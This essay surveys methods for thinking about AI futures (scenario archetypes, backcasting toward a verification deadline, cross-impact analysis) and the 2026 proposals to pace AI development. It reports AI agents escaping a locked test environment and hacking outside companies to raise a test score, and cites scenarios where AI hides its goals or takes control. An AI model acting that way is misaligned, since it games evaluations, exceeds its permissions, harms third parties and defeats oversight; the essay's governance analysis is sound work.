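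In the transformation archetype, AI takes over AI research and then improves faster than people can follow. By 2040 machines do nearly all cognitive work and much physical work. Most people live on investments or state payments because employers no longer need them. Whoever controls the most capable systems holds power, if anyone does control them. The crucial safety work is alignment and detecting hidden goals, which researchers would have to finish before anyone gave those systems control of power grids, armies or further AI research. Governments would also need to decide who owns the machines while voters still had some bargaining power. This scenario requires that something close to today's training methods can produce AI that does original research, and that investors keep paying for larger data centres until it does.

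Discipline requires the leading governments to care more about staying in control than about getting the benefits of AI quickly. By 2040 a treaty caps the capability of any AI that anyone may train. Inspectors count advanced chips and monitor the data centres that hold them. Below the cap, specialised systems help with medicine, energy and materials. The treaty's members and inspectors hold power, along with the few organisations they license. Verification matters more here than in the other three futures, because a government will respect the cap only if it can tell that its rivals do. Training a dangerous model would have to take so much hardware that nobody could hide it. The United States and China would also both have to prefer a shared limit to a race that either might win.

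### The 2026 proposals to slow AI down

Discipline seemed unlikely until the summer of 2026. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on 21 July OpenAI revealed its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company to pause training. He later said developers might have to pace AI so that society had time to protect itself.

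On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Willison (2026) reports that it had 1,324 signatories a few days later, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they want the tools in case a slowdown ever becomes necessary.

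*Policy on the AI Exponential* had compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. In November, Amodei outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), though he opposes a general pause. The legislation would require leading developers to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies, and it would allow the government to block dangerous training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

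The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, made a broader proposal on 30 November, calling on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

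One obstacle is competition. Suppose two AI companies each score 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race, but a company that races alone scores 4 and leaves its rival with 0. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and score 1. This is the prisoner's dilemma in Axios' headline. The signatories describe their position in much the same way, writing in a passage quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A national law could solve the problem among American companies but not between the United States and China.

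An international agreement would need verification, and AI is harder to inspect than missiles. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) points out that past treaties limited things that states could define and monitor, whereas AI may matter most through its effects on other systems. It also describes arms control institutions as being in poor condition. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons expired in February 2026 without a replacement. At that year's conference on the Nonproliferation Treaty, negotiators deleted every mention of AI from the draft and still could not agree on a final document.

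Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it was supposed to restrain. This is a reasonable worry about licences and expensive tests, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. In *Licensed utopia*, for example, a few licensed firms come to dominate the market. The worry is weaker for the waiting period, which would mainly delay the leading companies.

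The signatories may also be unrepresentative of their colleagues. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the commentator Zvi (2026) quotes a count from the evening of publication, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of those at Google and its AI lab DeepMind. More may have signed later, and those who hadn't signed may not have objected.

Someone who wants a real slowdown could object that the proposals are too weak. A wait of 60 to 90 days is short compared with the years it might take to build a verification system. The compact's four subjects do not include the speed of development. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a dedicated British AI bill, though a parliamentary committee had called for such a bill in September.

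Slowing down could also make safety research harder. In the fictional scenario *Unstable pause*, the United States and China ban companies from releasing their most capable models. Safety researchers outside the companies can then test their ideas only on older models, which may not be clever enough to deceive anyone. Development continues in secret, and in 2031 both governments start to relax the restrictions because they fear falling behind. Outside researchers' lack of access is a real problem that anyone drafting a pause should plan for.

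The three proposals are closer to Hines's new equilibrium, in which a system makes compromises so that it can carry on, than to discipline as Dator describes it. The signatories want time "to realize AI's potential", and Amodei wants short delays. The treaty-cap scenario would need a government willing to give up some of AI's benefits permanently.

### Which futures the experts left out

Sorting the scenarios by how they end shows where the gaps are. The table leaves out the Millennium Project's five scenarios because they are arranged on a scale from failure to success, which doesn't correspond to the archetypes. A war, an oppressive treaty and an AI takeover could all count as failures. But two of the project's authors have published separate scenarios that fit. In Wood's *Dateline* (2024), AI governance fails and humanity is extinct by 2036. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Theme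 5* includes Glenn's hope that by 2040 the world will have begun moving to a "self-actualization economy".

| Type | Government Office for Science | Centre for Future Generations | Wood and Glenn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued growth | Slow Burn; Open Frontier; Augmented Growth | A bright winter; The agent economy; Silicon blackmail | |
| New equilibrium | | Decentralised mayhem; Licensed utopia | |
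| Discipline, for survival | | Unstable pause; Multipolar world | |
| Discipline, for chosen values | | | |
| Collapse | | Hot war | Wood's extinction |
| Transformation | Transformation Economy; Take-Off | The cognitive revolution; Loss of control | Glenn's new economy |

Some of these placements are debatable. Augmented Growth could count as new equilibrium, because accidents lead governments to agree on safety standards. Transformation Economy is even harder to place. Its unemployment would qualify as collapse under Hines's loose definition, but its companies and markets work much as they do now. It belongs under transformation mainly because the office expects that society may eventually need a new social contract that doesn't depend on people working for a living.

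Six of the 15 outcomes in the two institutional sets fit the continued growth archetype, as Dator would expect from official planners. The Centre for Future Generations might object, since it argues that there is no business-as-usual scenario for AI, but continued growth doesn't have to be calm. In *Silicon blackmail*, American companies cut off much of Europe while the American economy booms, and nobody questions whether growth is the goal.

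Only one of the 15 scenarios is a collapse, and none of the five British ones is. This is understandable in a document for departments planning for 2030, because most policies depend on a functioning government. But a department could test a policy against all five scenarios without asking what would happen if the data centres stopped working.

None of these sets includes a scenario in which a society limits AI because it prefers to live without it. The closest is a subplot in Diplomacy, where AI-refusers hold gatherings without technology and support businesses that promise human service. Millions eventually join them. A full scenario could extend this to schools, hospitals and courts, which would rely on human judgement even where machines perform better. In both outcomes under discipline for survival, governments restrict AI because they fear it or each other, and neither arrangement looks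 stable. A planner who read only these sets might conclude that restraint always comes from fear and seldom lasts.

### Where the types are too broad

For AI, "collapse" can mean at least three things: an investment bust, social breakdown or extinction. Slow Burn describes a bust in which credit tightens and many start-ups fail in 2028, but Britain avoids a recession. In *A bright winter*, a similar crash gives people time to adjust, and AI becomes more useful in daily life. The continuation of *Hot war* describes social breakdown. An investor can prepare for a bust by holding cash, and a hospital can prepare for a breakdown by keeping paper records, but neither precaution would help against extinction.

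Wood's story shows how much these meanings differ. In 2028 a group that hates technology uses an AI to design a virus that kills nearly a billion people. This is a worse catastrophe than any in the other sets, yet society survives it. Governments briefly try to regulate AI and then lose interest, and developers who think safety work is too slow race to build a superintelligent system before a religious cult can. Climate disasters and cyberattacks follow, and nuclear weapons connected to faulty AI systems launch by accident.

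Dator's workshop exercise also doesn't work for extinction, because nobody can live well in that future and participants could only list ways to prevent it. A stress test has the same problem, because it asks whether a policy would still work in each scenario, and every policy fails if everyone dies. Policies differ in how much they would change the chance of extinction, but the four types contain no information about that. Wood calls his story "self-unfulfilling" and ends it with advice on avoiding the outcome, such as agreeing on warning signs in advance and acting on them. This is a sensible use of an extinction scenario, but it differs from Dator's exercise.

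The Transformation archetype includes both *The cognitive revolution* and *Loss of control*, which follow from self-improving AI and could look alike for years. In Take-Off, the economy grows while the AI hides its goals, so its faults seem isolated and the repairs seem to work. Disempowerment doesn't require deception, however. Looking beyond Transformation Economy, the Government Office for Science expects people to lose influence as they delegate more decisions, even if the AI remains secure.

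Dator refuses to label futures as best and worst cases. That is sound when people are choosing between a quiet village and a busy city, because the residents can change their minds later. But people who have permanently lost the ability to change course can't choose another future, even if they want one. An analyst could therefore split the transformation archetype in two, according to whether people could still reverse a major decision that AI had made.

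### Pairing AI futures with social ones

Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024), in *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society*, propose treating AI and society separately at first. They imagine someone in the 1930s who understands that physics makes an atomic bomb possible, but who could hardly have foreseen Hiroshima and the Cold War from the physics alone. That person would also have needed to consider that a world war might be at its height when the bomb was ready. If scientists had made the same discoveries a few years earlier, the bomb would have arrived during the Depression, with Germany rearming and Japan expanding into China. The result might have been an early nuclear war, or perhaps enough fear to prevent a war. Virmajoki and Laakkonen claim only that the same technology would have had a very different history.

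In the dual approach, the analyst writes one set of scenarios about how AI might develop and another about the setting it might enter, which could be the whole world or a single organisation. The analyst then "injects" each AI scenario into each setting. In the paper's example, an AI tool finds connections between research in different fields. Universities that already encourage researchers to work across disciplines could benefit from it, but it would achieve little in universities where departments keep to themselves.

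This helps to explain why AI can lead to all four archetypes. If the AI of Take-Off arrived in a society committed to growth, companies would probably sell it as fast as they could build data centres. A disciplined society might confine it to a few guarded laboratories, while a government already losing a war might give it command of the army. In a simpler example from the British scenarios, AI is equally capable in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, but unemployment is stable in one and at recession levels in the other. Much of the difference is in how far employers keep people involved and how many companies control the technology. The office chose those outcomes, so they don't prove that social conditions matter this much, but someone studying only AI capability would not have considered whether they do.

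The approach has practical drawbacks. Pairing five AI scenarios with five social ones gives 25 combinations, and Virmajoki and Laakkonen don't provide a way to discard those that make no sense. They also divide AI by what inspired its methods (brains, genetics, lines of descent and physics), which reveals little about what it could do or who would control it. The British set's three capability levels would be more useful to a strategist.

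Advanced AI also differs from the bomb in how early it affects society. Hardly anyone outside the Manhattan Project knew about the bomb before August 1945, so it had little effect on ordinary life until it was finished. AI is already changing jobs and military plans while developers are still improving it. Virmajoki and Laakkonen accept that technology and society shape each other, but injecting a finished AI scenario into a finished social one captures only one direction of that influence. The analyst would have to revise the social scenario and then perhaps the AI scenario, since a society with high unemployment may stop paying for data centres.

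## Backcasting from a wanted future with AI

Backcasting is for a planner who wants a particular future and needs to know what would have to happen first. A set of scenarios instead helps a planner prepare for futures that other people or events may bring about.

### From energy policy to public workshops

In the 1970s, energy forecasters usually assumed that consumption would keep growing as it had before, and concluded that countries would need many more large fossil-fuel and nuclear power stations. Amory Lovins, an American energy analyst, argued that future demand depended mainly on policies that governments were still free to choose. He proposed describing a desirable energy system first, such as one with low demand and renewable supply, then working back to the policies that would produce it. John Robinson, a Canadian researcher, named the method "energy backcasting" in 1982. He intended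 it to compare how feasible different energy futures were and what each would mean for society and the environment, rather than to produce blueprints.

Researchers began applying backcasting to sustainability more generally in about 1985, according to *Consolidating backcasting* (Kishita, Höjer and Quist, 2024). In the early 1990s, groups in the Netherlands, Sweden and Canada started to involve stakeholders and citizens. Philip Vergragt helped to develop this participatory version in a Dutch government programme on sustainable technology, and he and Jaco Quist later used it in a European project on households. The Dutch programme looked 40 to 50 years ahead and aimed to cut the environmental damage from each unit of consumption by a factor of 20. That target is based on a doubling of the world's population, a fivefold rise in wealth per person and the need to halve total damage (2 × 5 × 2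 = 20).

The work usually comes down to six steps:

1. State the goal and its date. Quist (2007) uses the example of replacing 40% of meat with new protein foods by 2040.
2. Describe the end state, including what people eat and who produces it.
3. Find the preconditions, meaning whatever has to be true for the end state to exist. In Quist's example, meat has to occupy a different place in the culture, and the new foods have to benefit consumers.
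4. Place the preconditions on a timeline, starting at the end date and working backwards.
5. Assign each precondition to someone who could bring it about.
6. Compare the earliest steps with the present. If one of them should already have happened, change the path, the date or the goal.

Working backwards is the least developed part of backcasting. Two influential Dutch versions of the method list it as a separate step but don't name a technique for it. Kishita and colleagues restrict backcasting to goals that need structural change. A group that can reach its goal without such change should use ordinary planning.

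In *Backcasting for a sustainable future*, Quist examined what had become of three Dutch backcasting exercises, on meat substitutes, household food and rural land use, seven to ten years after they ended. He found that backcasting can lead to substantial new activity, mostly in niches, but that this depended on networks of people who could find the resources to continue. Three cases can't show whether the same people would have done the same things without the exercises.

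### What a Hungarian panel wanted from AI

For *Entangled AI* (2024), Köves, Feher and colleagues searched the leading journals and found no earlier backcasting project on the preferred future of AI in general. They recruited 16 people in Hungary who worked with AI or technology, including developers, academics, a lawyer and a journalist, and held two one-day workshops in the summer of 2022.

On the first day, the participants moved between small groups and wrote short headlines from an ideal future. The researchers combined these into a single vision, which the participants reviewed before the second workshop. The participants then set goals for 2060 in four areas and proposed steps towards them for 2050, 2040 and 2025. Afterwards, the researchers spent about ten hours turning the discussions into a systems map, a diagram whose arrows show which factors strengthen or weaken others.

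Individual well-being is at the centre of the map. Ten factors influence it directly, and the participants treated it as the purpose of the whole system. Many factors also influence ecological sustainability, social justice, social well-being and social resilience, and the researchers interpret these as the areas where AI could contribute most. The participants wanted decentralised ownership of AI, less profit-driven activity, and the right to opt out of using AI.

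The factors with only outgoing arrows are the preconditions. People would have to respect the planet's limits and keep control over the direction of AI, even once it could develop itself. The technology would have to be open source, and the public would need a say in collective decisions. Society would also have to reward useful activities beyond paid work.

Köves and colleagues call the result "entangled AI", meaning that AI, people, society and nature depend on one another so closely that AI should serve all of them at once. The participants didn't use the term, which comes from quantum physics, where entangled particles remain connected at a distance. The comparison with physics adds little, because the parts of many ordinary systems also depend on one another.

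A more serious weakness is that the map doesn't show what would produce respect for the planet's limits. That respect counts as a precondition because no arrow leads into it. Someone working backwards would have to ask which law, price or change in education might bring it about, and who would be responsible. The paper's three policy recommendations don't address these questions. They are to mix technical and social concepts in debates about AI, to use backcasting, and to repeat such exercises regularly.

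The panel included only one woman, and all its members were white, which the researchers say reflects who develops AI in Hungary. They credit backcasting with avoiding pessimistic and extreme results, but they had asked for an ideal future, so the absence of pessimism isn't a finding about AI. The workshops also took place a few months before ChatGPT's release, and their first milestone, 2025, has already passed.

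### Adding history to a backcast

RAND and the Long Run Institute, which applies history to present decisions, tried a different approach with 12 participants in Washington on 12 June 2024. The participants included business leaders, technologists, government staff and two former members of Congress, one from each party (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025, *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance*). Most already had some connection to the organisers.

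The organisers supplied two desirable futures set in 2045. They adapted *Rising Choir* from a competition run by Existential Hope, a project that collects positive visions of the future. In this scenario, an open-source AI tool called V.O.I.C.E. gathers everyone's opinions and makes direct democracy possible at every level, from neighbourhood decisions to international treaties. This world has two humanoid robots for every person, but no AGI. RAND staff wrote the second scenario, *The Singularis*, in which people with AI implants live peacefully alongside people without them, and everyone works ten hours a week.

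Each group took one scenario and imagined that its members had written a bestseller in 2045 explaining how that future came about. A journalist who covers AI then interviewed a representative of each group as if the book were real. Over lunch, the organisers presented three historical case studies on machines that displaced workers, the booms and crashes that accompanied technologies such as electricity, and the monopolies of the late 19th century. The groups then revised their stories.

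In the morning, the *Rising Choir* group mostly disputed its scenario. It doubted, for example, that AI could make the world economy 20 times larger by 2045, which would require growth of about 16% a year for two decades. The *Singularis* group did more backcasting. In its account, patients with chronic diseases demand AI implants, regulators approve them as treatments, and the treatments gradually become enhancements. This led the group to ask who would decide which enhancements to allow, a practical question because about 60% of Americans have a chronic condition.

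In the broader afternoon discussions, participants considered whether AI services might become essential utilities, like electricity, and whether competition law could keep up with monopolies that form quickly. They also worried that governments had few sources of technical advice outside the large AI companies.

Lempert and colleagues think the case studies helped to widen the discussion, but they did not formally evaluate this. The groups had also spent the morning airing their objections, so their afternoon discussions might have broadened even without them. The report sensibly proposes comparing workshops with and without the historical case studies. It also recommends letting participants write their own scenarios. That would probably have saved much of the morning, because a group has little reason to plan a route to a future it doesn't want or believe in.

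### A contest that began after the hard part

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, ran a *Worldbuilding competition* that asked the public to describe hopeful futures with AI. Entries had to be set in 2045, in a world where AGI has existed for at least five years. In this world, the United States, the European Union and China have kept an uneasy balance of power, and there have been no major wars or other global catastrophes. Prizes totaled up to $100,000, and 144 teams from 44 countries took part.

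Each team submitted a timeline from 2022 to 2045 with at least two events and one statistic for every year. Teams also had to answer set questions, describe a day in the lives of two people and produce a piece of art, music or video. The timeline forced entrants to be more specific than the Hungarian panel had been. A team that wrote that society had become fairer also had to say what happened and in which year.

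But the rules guaranteed the most important precondition, that humanity had survived the arrival of AGI. Entrants could describe a method for aligning AI without showing that it would work. In a Future of Life Institute podcast, one entrant said it was "extremely contrived" that AGI arrived as fast as it did in their story and people still handled it well enough to survive. Their best guess was that humanity does survive, because AGI develops much more slowly.

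*Core Central*, another team's entry, shared second place. The Future of Life Institute describes a world governed by a single central AGI system, which eventually moves it beyond nation states. The Hungarian panel wanted almost the opposite because it thought centralised AI would make society dependent and fragile.

### Theories of victory

People who work on AI governance have their own version of backcasting, called a theory of victory. Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, defines this as a description of how humanity avoids an existential catastrophe, together with the path that leads there. It argues that it is easier to design a strategy to reach one outcome than to avoid a whole set of them.

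*What success looks like*, by Hobbhahn, Räuker and colleagues, sketches six ways the arrival of transformative AI (AI that changes society on a very large scale) could go well.

| Route | What happens | How plausible they find it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy alignment | AI turns out not to seek power, and researchers can inspect models that malfunction | Not likely |
| Many safeguards | Tests, outside attacks on models, off switches and contingency plans catch one another's failures | More plausible than easy alignment |
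| Accident and regulation | A financial firm's AI crashes the stock market, and governments restrict advanced AI | Somewhat unlikely, but more likely than the two routes above |
| Luck | The first transformative AI happens to follow its operators' intentions and helps to align later systems | Unlikely |
| US–China cooperation | The great powers restrict and monitor development until joint research produces aligned AI | Possible only if all the relevant powers are very willing to cooperate |
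| A national "Apollo project" | One government gets far enough ahead to spend heavily on safety | Doubtful, because such a lead is hard to gain and to measure |

Readers found gaps in these stories. One pointed out that easy alignment doesn't settle whose goals the AI would follow, so a malicious group could still build an obedient system. Another doubted that a stock market crash would help much, because governments would probably restrict AI in finance but let companies continue building larger models. That seems right, so a backcast should include the step between an accident and the law that follows. Advocates who expect an accident could draft a broader law beforehand.

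In separate work, Max Räuker and Michael Aird sorted theories of victory into five categories, which Convergence Analysis says largely overlap with these six. Convergence Analysis proposes that a good theory of victory should be plausible, guide action and be sustainable. The lucky route doesn't guide action, because luck can't be planned.

Sustainability matters because small risks accumulate. If the risk of an existential catastrophe is 1% a year, the chance of getting through a century without one is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of a catastrophe within the century is about 63%. Halving the yearly risk to 0.5% reduces this to about 39%, but the chance reaches 63% again over two centuries. If the yearly risk instead starts at 1% and shrinks by a twentieth every year, the total chance of a catastrophe never exceeds about 18%.

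A strategy that keeps the risk low and constant therefore only gives people more time. Convergence Analysis accepts that this may be the best option at first, as long as people use the time to find something better. Most of the six routes end too early to pass this test. When a reader asked how stable they would be, the reply was that no realistic scenario felt more stable than nuclear weapons do today.

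### Working back from March 2028

An example shows what backcasting can add to a theory of victory. Suppose the goal is for governments to be able to verify limits on training the most capable models before AI research is automated. One possible deadline is March 2028, the date by which OpenAI said it was aiming to have an automated AI researcher (*Research acceleration*, September 2026).

The order matters because automated researchers might find ways to train equally capable models with far fewer chips. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) finds that nuclear-style governance may suit AI that poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and has physical assets that inspectors can monitor. It is a poor fit for AI that is dangerous but easily accessible. If frontier training stopped needing large data centres, inspectors would have much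 less to monitor.

In the end state, the United States and China have agreed on a limit on the computing power anyone may use to train a model. Each can tell whether a large data centre is training a model above the limit or only running existing ones, without learning the other's commercial or military secrets. Each can also detect a violation early enough to respond.

The table runs backward from that point, on the assumption that each step has to finish before the next one starts. The durations are guesses, chosen to be fairly optimistic.

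| Precondition, latest first | Who has to act | Time needed | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors reliably catch staged violations in a trial | Both governments and a joint inspectorate | 6 months | September 2027 |
| Operators have counted their advanced chips and installed monitoring equipment at the largest sites | Chip makers and data centre companies | 9 months | December 2026 |
| The two governments agree on the limit, access for inspectors and the response to violations | American and Chinese negotiators | 12 months | December 2025 |
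| Engineers have built monitoring equipment that both sides trust | Government laboratories, chip makers and outside testers | 12 months | December 2024 |

The whole path takes 39 months, but only 15 remain as of December 2026. Installation and the trial would use all of them, leaving no time for the agreement or the trusted equipment. Negotiators should have started a year ago and engineers two years ago.

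This result doesn't depend much on the exact guesses. With every duration halved, the path still takes 19.5 months. It fits the available time only if the engineers also work during the negotiations, which reduces the total to 13.5 months and leaves six weeks to spare, but the governments would then be negotiating over equipment that didn't exist yet.

A planner can respond by moving the deadline, but the 60-to-90-day waiting period in one of the 2026 proposals to pace AI would cover only two or three months of a 24-month gap. OpenAI might also miss its target, though another company could reach the same point first. Automation will probably arrive gradually, so even a late verification system might prevent some of the harm.

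The other option is to choose a smaller goal for March 2028. Each government could require its own companies to report large training runs and keep records of where advanced chips are. It could also watch the other country's largest sites by satellite and invite foreign inspectors to a few of its own. None of this would catch a determined cheat, but it would give negotiators a starting point, and most of it could begin before a treaty exists. In any case, engineers should start on the monitoring equipment now, because every later agreement would need it.

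### Disagreement, rivals and time

People disagree about which future to work back from. *Four visions of Transformative AI success* divides them, in deliberate caricature, into those who want AI helpers, those who want autonomous AI, those who would rather enhance human brains, and those who don't want transformative AI at all. The conditions one goal requires can also undermine another. The Hungarian panel wanted open-source AI with many owners, but the verification plan works best if a few large companies do all the frontier training.

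Lempert and colleagues reply that imagining several utopias can help identify near-term policies compatible with all of them. Forethought, a research organisation, proposes aiming for "viatopia", an intermediate state from which society is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Some policies do suit different visions of the future. For example, records of advanced chips would be useful both to someone who wants a permanent ban on transformative AI and to someone who wants only a short pause. But with other choices, such as whether to publish the most capable models, any decision favours one vision over another. Aiming for viatopia would also require people to agree on what counts as being on track.

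Rivals are a harder problem. Köves and colleagues note that backcasting assumes stakeholders can deliberately create the future they want, but a frontier training limit needs the consent of governments that may prefer to win. The Hungarian and RAND workshops didn't have to persuade an opponent, and the contest's rules settled the balance of power in advance. A planner can treat a rival's cooperation as another precondition and ask what would make it worthwhile for the rival. In the "Apollo project" route, for example, the leading country offers others access to its best AI if they stop developing their own, and puts countries that refuse at a disadvantage. The offer might fail, but it gives the rival a reason to agree.

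Backcasting is also harder to use when timelines are short, because researchers designed it for slow changes. Kishita and colleagues give 10 to 20 years as an example of the "short term", and replacing an energy system can take 40 or 50. A year of workshops might use up most of the time left to act, but a few people can work out a table like the one above in an afternoon. Finding out which plans are already too late is especially useful when time is short.

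Finally, a single path can easily fail. If each of the four steps towards verification has an 80% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, the whole path has only a 41% chance of success. Adding detail makes a path easier to follow but less likely to happen exactly as written.

Kok and colleagues (2011) combined backcasting with exploratory scenarios to study the future of Europe's fresh water. A strategist could do the same with the British government's AI scenarios and work back from the verification goal in each of them. In Augmented Growth, where countries cooperate closely, the full plan might work if there were enough time. Slow Burn might allow that time, because progress slows after 2028. In Take-Off, countries barely cooperate, so a government would have to rely on satellites and on reports from its own companies. Chip records would help in all three scenarios, which is a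 good reason to start with them.

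## Cross-impact analysis: how one event changes the odds of others

The success of a plan to limit AI training depends partly on events outside the plan. A serious AI incident might make governments more willing to accept a limit, while a war over Taiwan might end the negotiations. Cross-impact analysis is a way of estimating such effects for a set of events and working out their combined effect.

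### From a card game to a computer program

Ted Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed the method in 1966 and first used it in a game called *Future*, which the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company gave away as a promotion. As Gordon (1994) recalls in *Cross-Impact Method*, each card described a possible event and gave its probability, and players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether it happened. If it did, they turned the card over and followed the instructions on the back, which might be to raise the probability of event 12 by 10% and lower that of event 53 by 15%. By the end, players had one stack of events that had happened and another of events that hadn't, which together made a scenario.

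Players could also "invest" in an event, much as a government might fund research. It could be better to invest in a different event that would make the one they wanted more likely. Strategists are often in the same position. A foundation can't buy a treaty, for example, but it can pay for monitoring equipment that makes one easier to agree on.

In 1968 Gordon and his colleague Hayward programmed a computer at the University of California, Los Angeles, to play the game. They rated each influence from −10 to +10, had the computer play many times, and counted how often each event occurred. This use of repeated random trials is called Monte Carlo simulation. Later users included the CIA, which applied cross-impact analysis to the future of Rhodesia, and consultants for the Paris Airport Authority, who studied events that could affect air traffic up to 1990.

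### The procedure

The version in Gordon's 1994 chapter works as follows:

1. Choose the events and a date. Most studies use between 10 and 40 events.
2. Ask experts for the probability that each event will occur by that date.
3. For each pair of events, ask: if this one occurs, what is the new probability of that one? Every event can affect every other event but not itself, so *n* events require *n*² − *n* answers.
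4. Convert the probabilities into odds by dividing each probability by one minus itself. Then divide the new odds by the old to get an odds ratio. If one event raises another's probability from 25% to 60%, the odds go from 0.33 to 1.5, and the ratio is 4.5.
5. Pick an event at random and draw a random number between 0 and 1. The event occurs if the number is below its probability.
6. Multiply the odds of the other events by the appropriate ratios. There is one set of ratios for when the event occurs and another for when it doesn't.
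7. Continue until every event has either occurred or not. This completes one run.
8. Repeat the run many times and count how often each event occurs.

Odds are useful here because an analyst can multiply them by any positive number and the result will still convert to a valid probability. Adding 15 percentage points to a probability of 90% would give 105%, which is impossible.

To test a policy, the analyst changes a starting probability or adds a new event, reruns the simulation and compares the results. If something unexpected changes, the analyst can trace the chain of influences that produced it.

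Experts can estimate the starting probabilities in two ways. They may judge each event as if none of the others had happened, in which case the simulation adds the effects of the others. Or they may already allow for the other events, an approach Gordon considers more elegant and says is common. The simulation should then roughly reproduce the experts' figures, and any gap comes from inconsistent judgements or from interactions among three or more events. An analyst who confuses the two approaches will count some influences twice.

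### Which answers are possible

If the starting probabilities already allow for the other events, they restrict what an expert can consistently answer in step 3. Take any two events, A and B, and write P(A|B) for the probability of A given that B occurs. A has to happen either with B or without it, so:

P(A) = P(B) × P(A|B) + (1 − P(B)) × P(A|not B)

Solving for P(A|B) gives:

P(A|B) = [P(A) − (1 − P(B)) × P(A|not B)] / P(B)

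The expert has already estimated P(A) and P(B). P(A|not B) is unknown, but it must be between 0 and 1. Setting it to 0 gives the highest possible value of P(A|B), and setting it to 1 gives the lowest:

(P(A) − 1 + P(B)) / P(B) ≤ P(A|B) ≤ P(A) / P(B)

A lower limit below 0 counts as 0, and an upper limit above 1 counts as 1. (Gordon's chapter misprints the inequality sign when it gives the lower limit by itself, but has it right in the combined formula.)

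In Gordon's example, event A has a 50% chance and event B a 60% chance. Out of 100 imagined futures, A happens in 50 and B in 60, so they must happen together in at least 10. P(A|B) must therefore be at least 10/60, or about 17%, and at most 50/60, or about 83%. An expert who thinks B would rule out A has given inconsistent estimates and must decide which to change. Gordon regards what people learn from such corrections as one of the method's main benefits, and they can learn it before anyone runs a simulation.

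### An incident and a treaty

Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst gives a binding international limit on AI training (B) a 20% chance by 2030 and a serious AI incident (C) a 50% chance. The probability of a limit given an incident, P(B|C), then cannot exceed 0.2/0.5, or 40%. If the analyst believes an incident would make a limit more likely than not, at least one of the starting figures has to change.

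Suppose the analyst settles on a 35% chance of a limit if an incident occurs. The chance of a limit without an incident is then (0.2 − 0.5 × 0.35)/0.5, or 5%. A view that seems moderate about the effect of an incident therefore implies that a limit is very unlikely without one. The odds of a limit start at 0.25. An incident multiplies them by about 2.15, and the absence of one multiplies them by about 0.21.

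If the 35% and 5% stay fixed, the analyst can see how the chance of a limit depends on the chance of an incident:

| Chance of a serious incident | Chance of a binding limit |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 80% | 29% |
| 100% | 35% |

A safety programme that cut the chance of an incident from 50% to 20% would therefore nearly halve the chance of a limit. This is no reason to let incidents happen, since the purpose of the limit is to prevent harm. Advocates could instead work to make a limit more likely without an incident. Raising that chance from 5% to 15% would bring the overall chance back up to 19%, even with the safety programme in place.

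These calculations assume that the safety programme changes only how likely an incident is, not how governments would respond to one. They also assume that incidents cause limits. If incidents and limits tended to occur together for some other reason, such as growing public attention to AI, preventing incidents might not affect the chance of a limit.

### Two meanings of "if"

The same problem appears when we reverse the question and ask how likely a serious incident is if governments agree on a limit. An expert thinking about causes might lower the probability from 50% to 30% because the limit would stop some dangerous training. Another, thinking about evidence, would raise it, reasoning that governments had probably agreed because of an incident. With the numbers above, the probability of both an incident and a limit is 0.5 × 0.35, or 17.5%, so the probability of an incident given a limit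 is 0.175/0.2, or 87.5%.

Gordon's question can be read either way, so both answers are sensible, but only 87.5% is a conditional probability. Roponen and Salo point out in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis* that a conditional probability doesn't depend on which event comes first.

His own sample matrix only works as a set of causal influences. Event 1 starts with a probability of 25% and event 2 with 40%. If event 2 occurs, the probability of event 1 rises to 60%, so the chance of both is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If event 1 occurs, the probability of event 2 rises to 50%, so the chance of both is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. But the chance of both events can have only one value. The limits on P(A|B) don't reveal this error because they apply to each answer separately, and both answers fall within them.

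Elsewhere in the matrix, event 1 makes event 3 more likely, but event 3 makes event 1 less likely. Causal effects can run in opposite directions like this, but conditional probabilities can't, because if learning of one event raises the probability of a second, learning of the second must also raise the probability of the first. In Gordon's longer example, on the chemical industry, declining returns on conventional research raise from 25% to 50% the chance that chemists will do much of their research on computers. Doing research on computers lowers the chance of declining returns from 20% to 5%. A problem leads people to adopt a solution, which then reduces the problem, just as an incident might lead to a limit that prevents further incidents.

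However, a cause has to come before its effect, so the order of events now matters. Events 1 and 2 both occur in 24% of runs if the computer always decides event 2 first, 12.5% if it always decides event 1 first, and about 18% if the order is random. The last figure follows from neither of the expert's answers. Each event still occurs as often as the expert said it would, so an analyst who checked only the totals wouldn't notice anything wrong.

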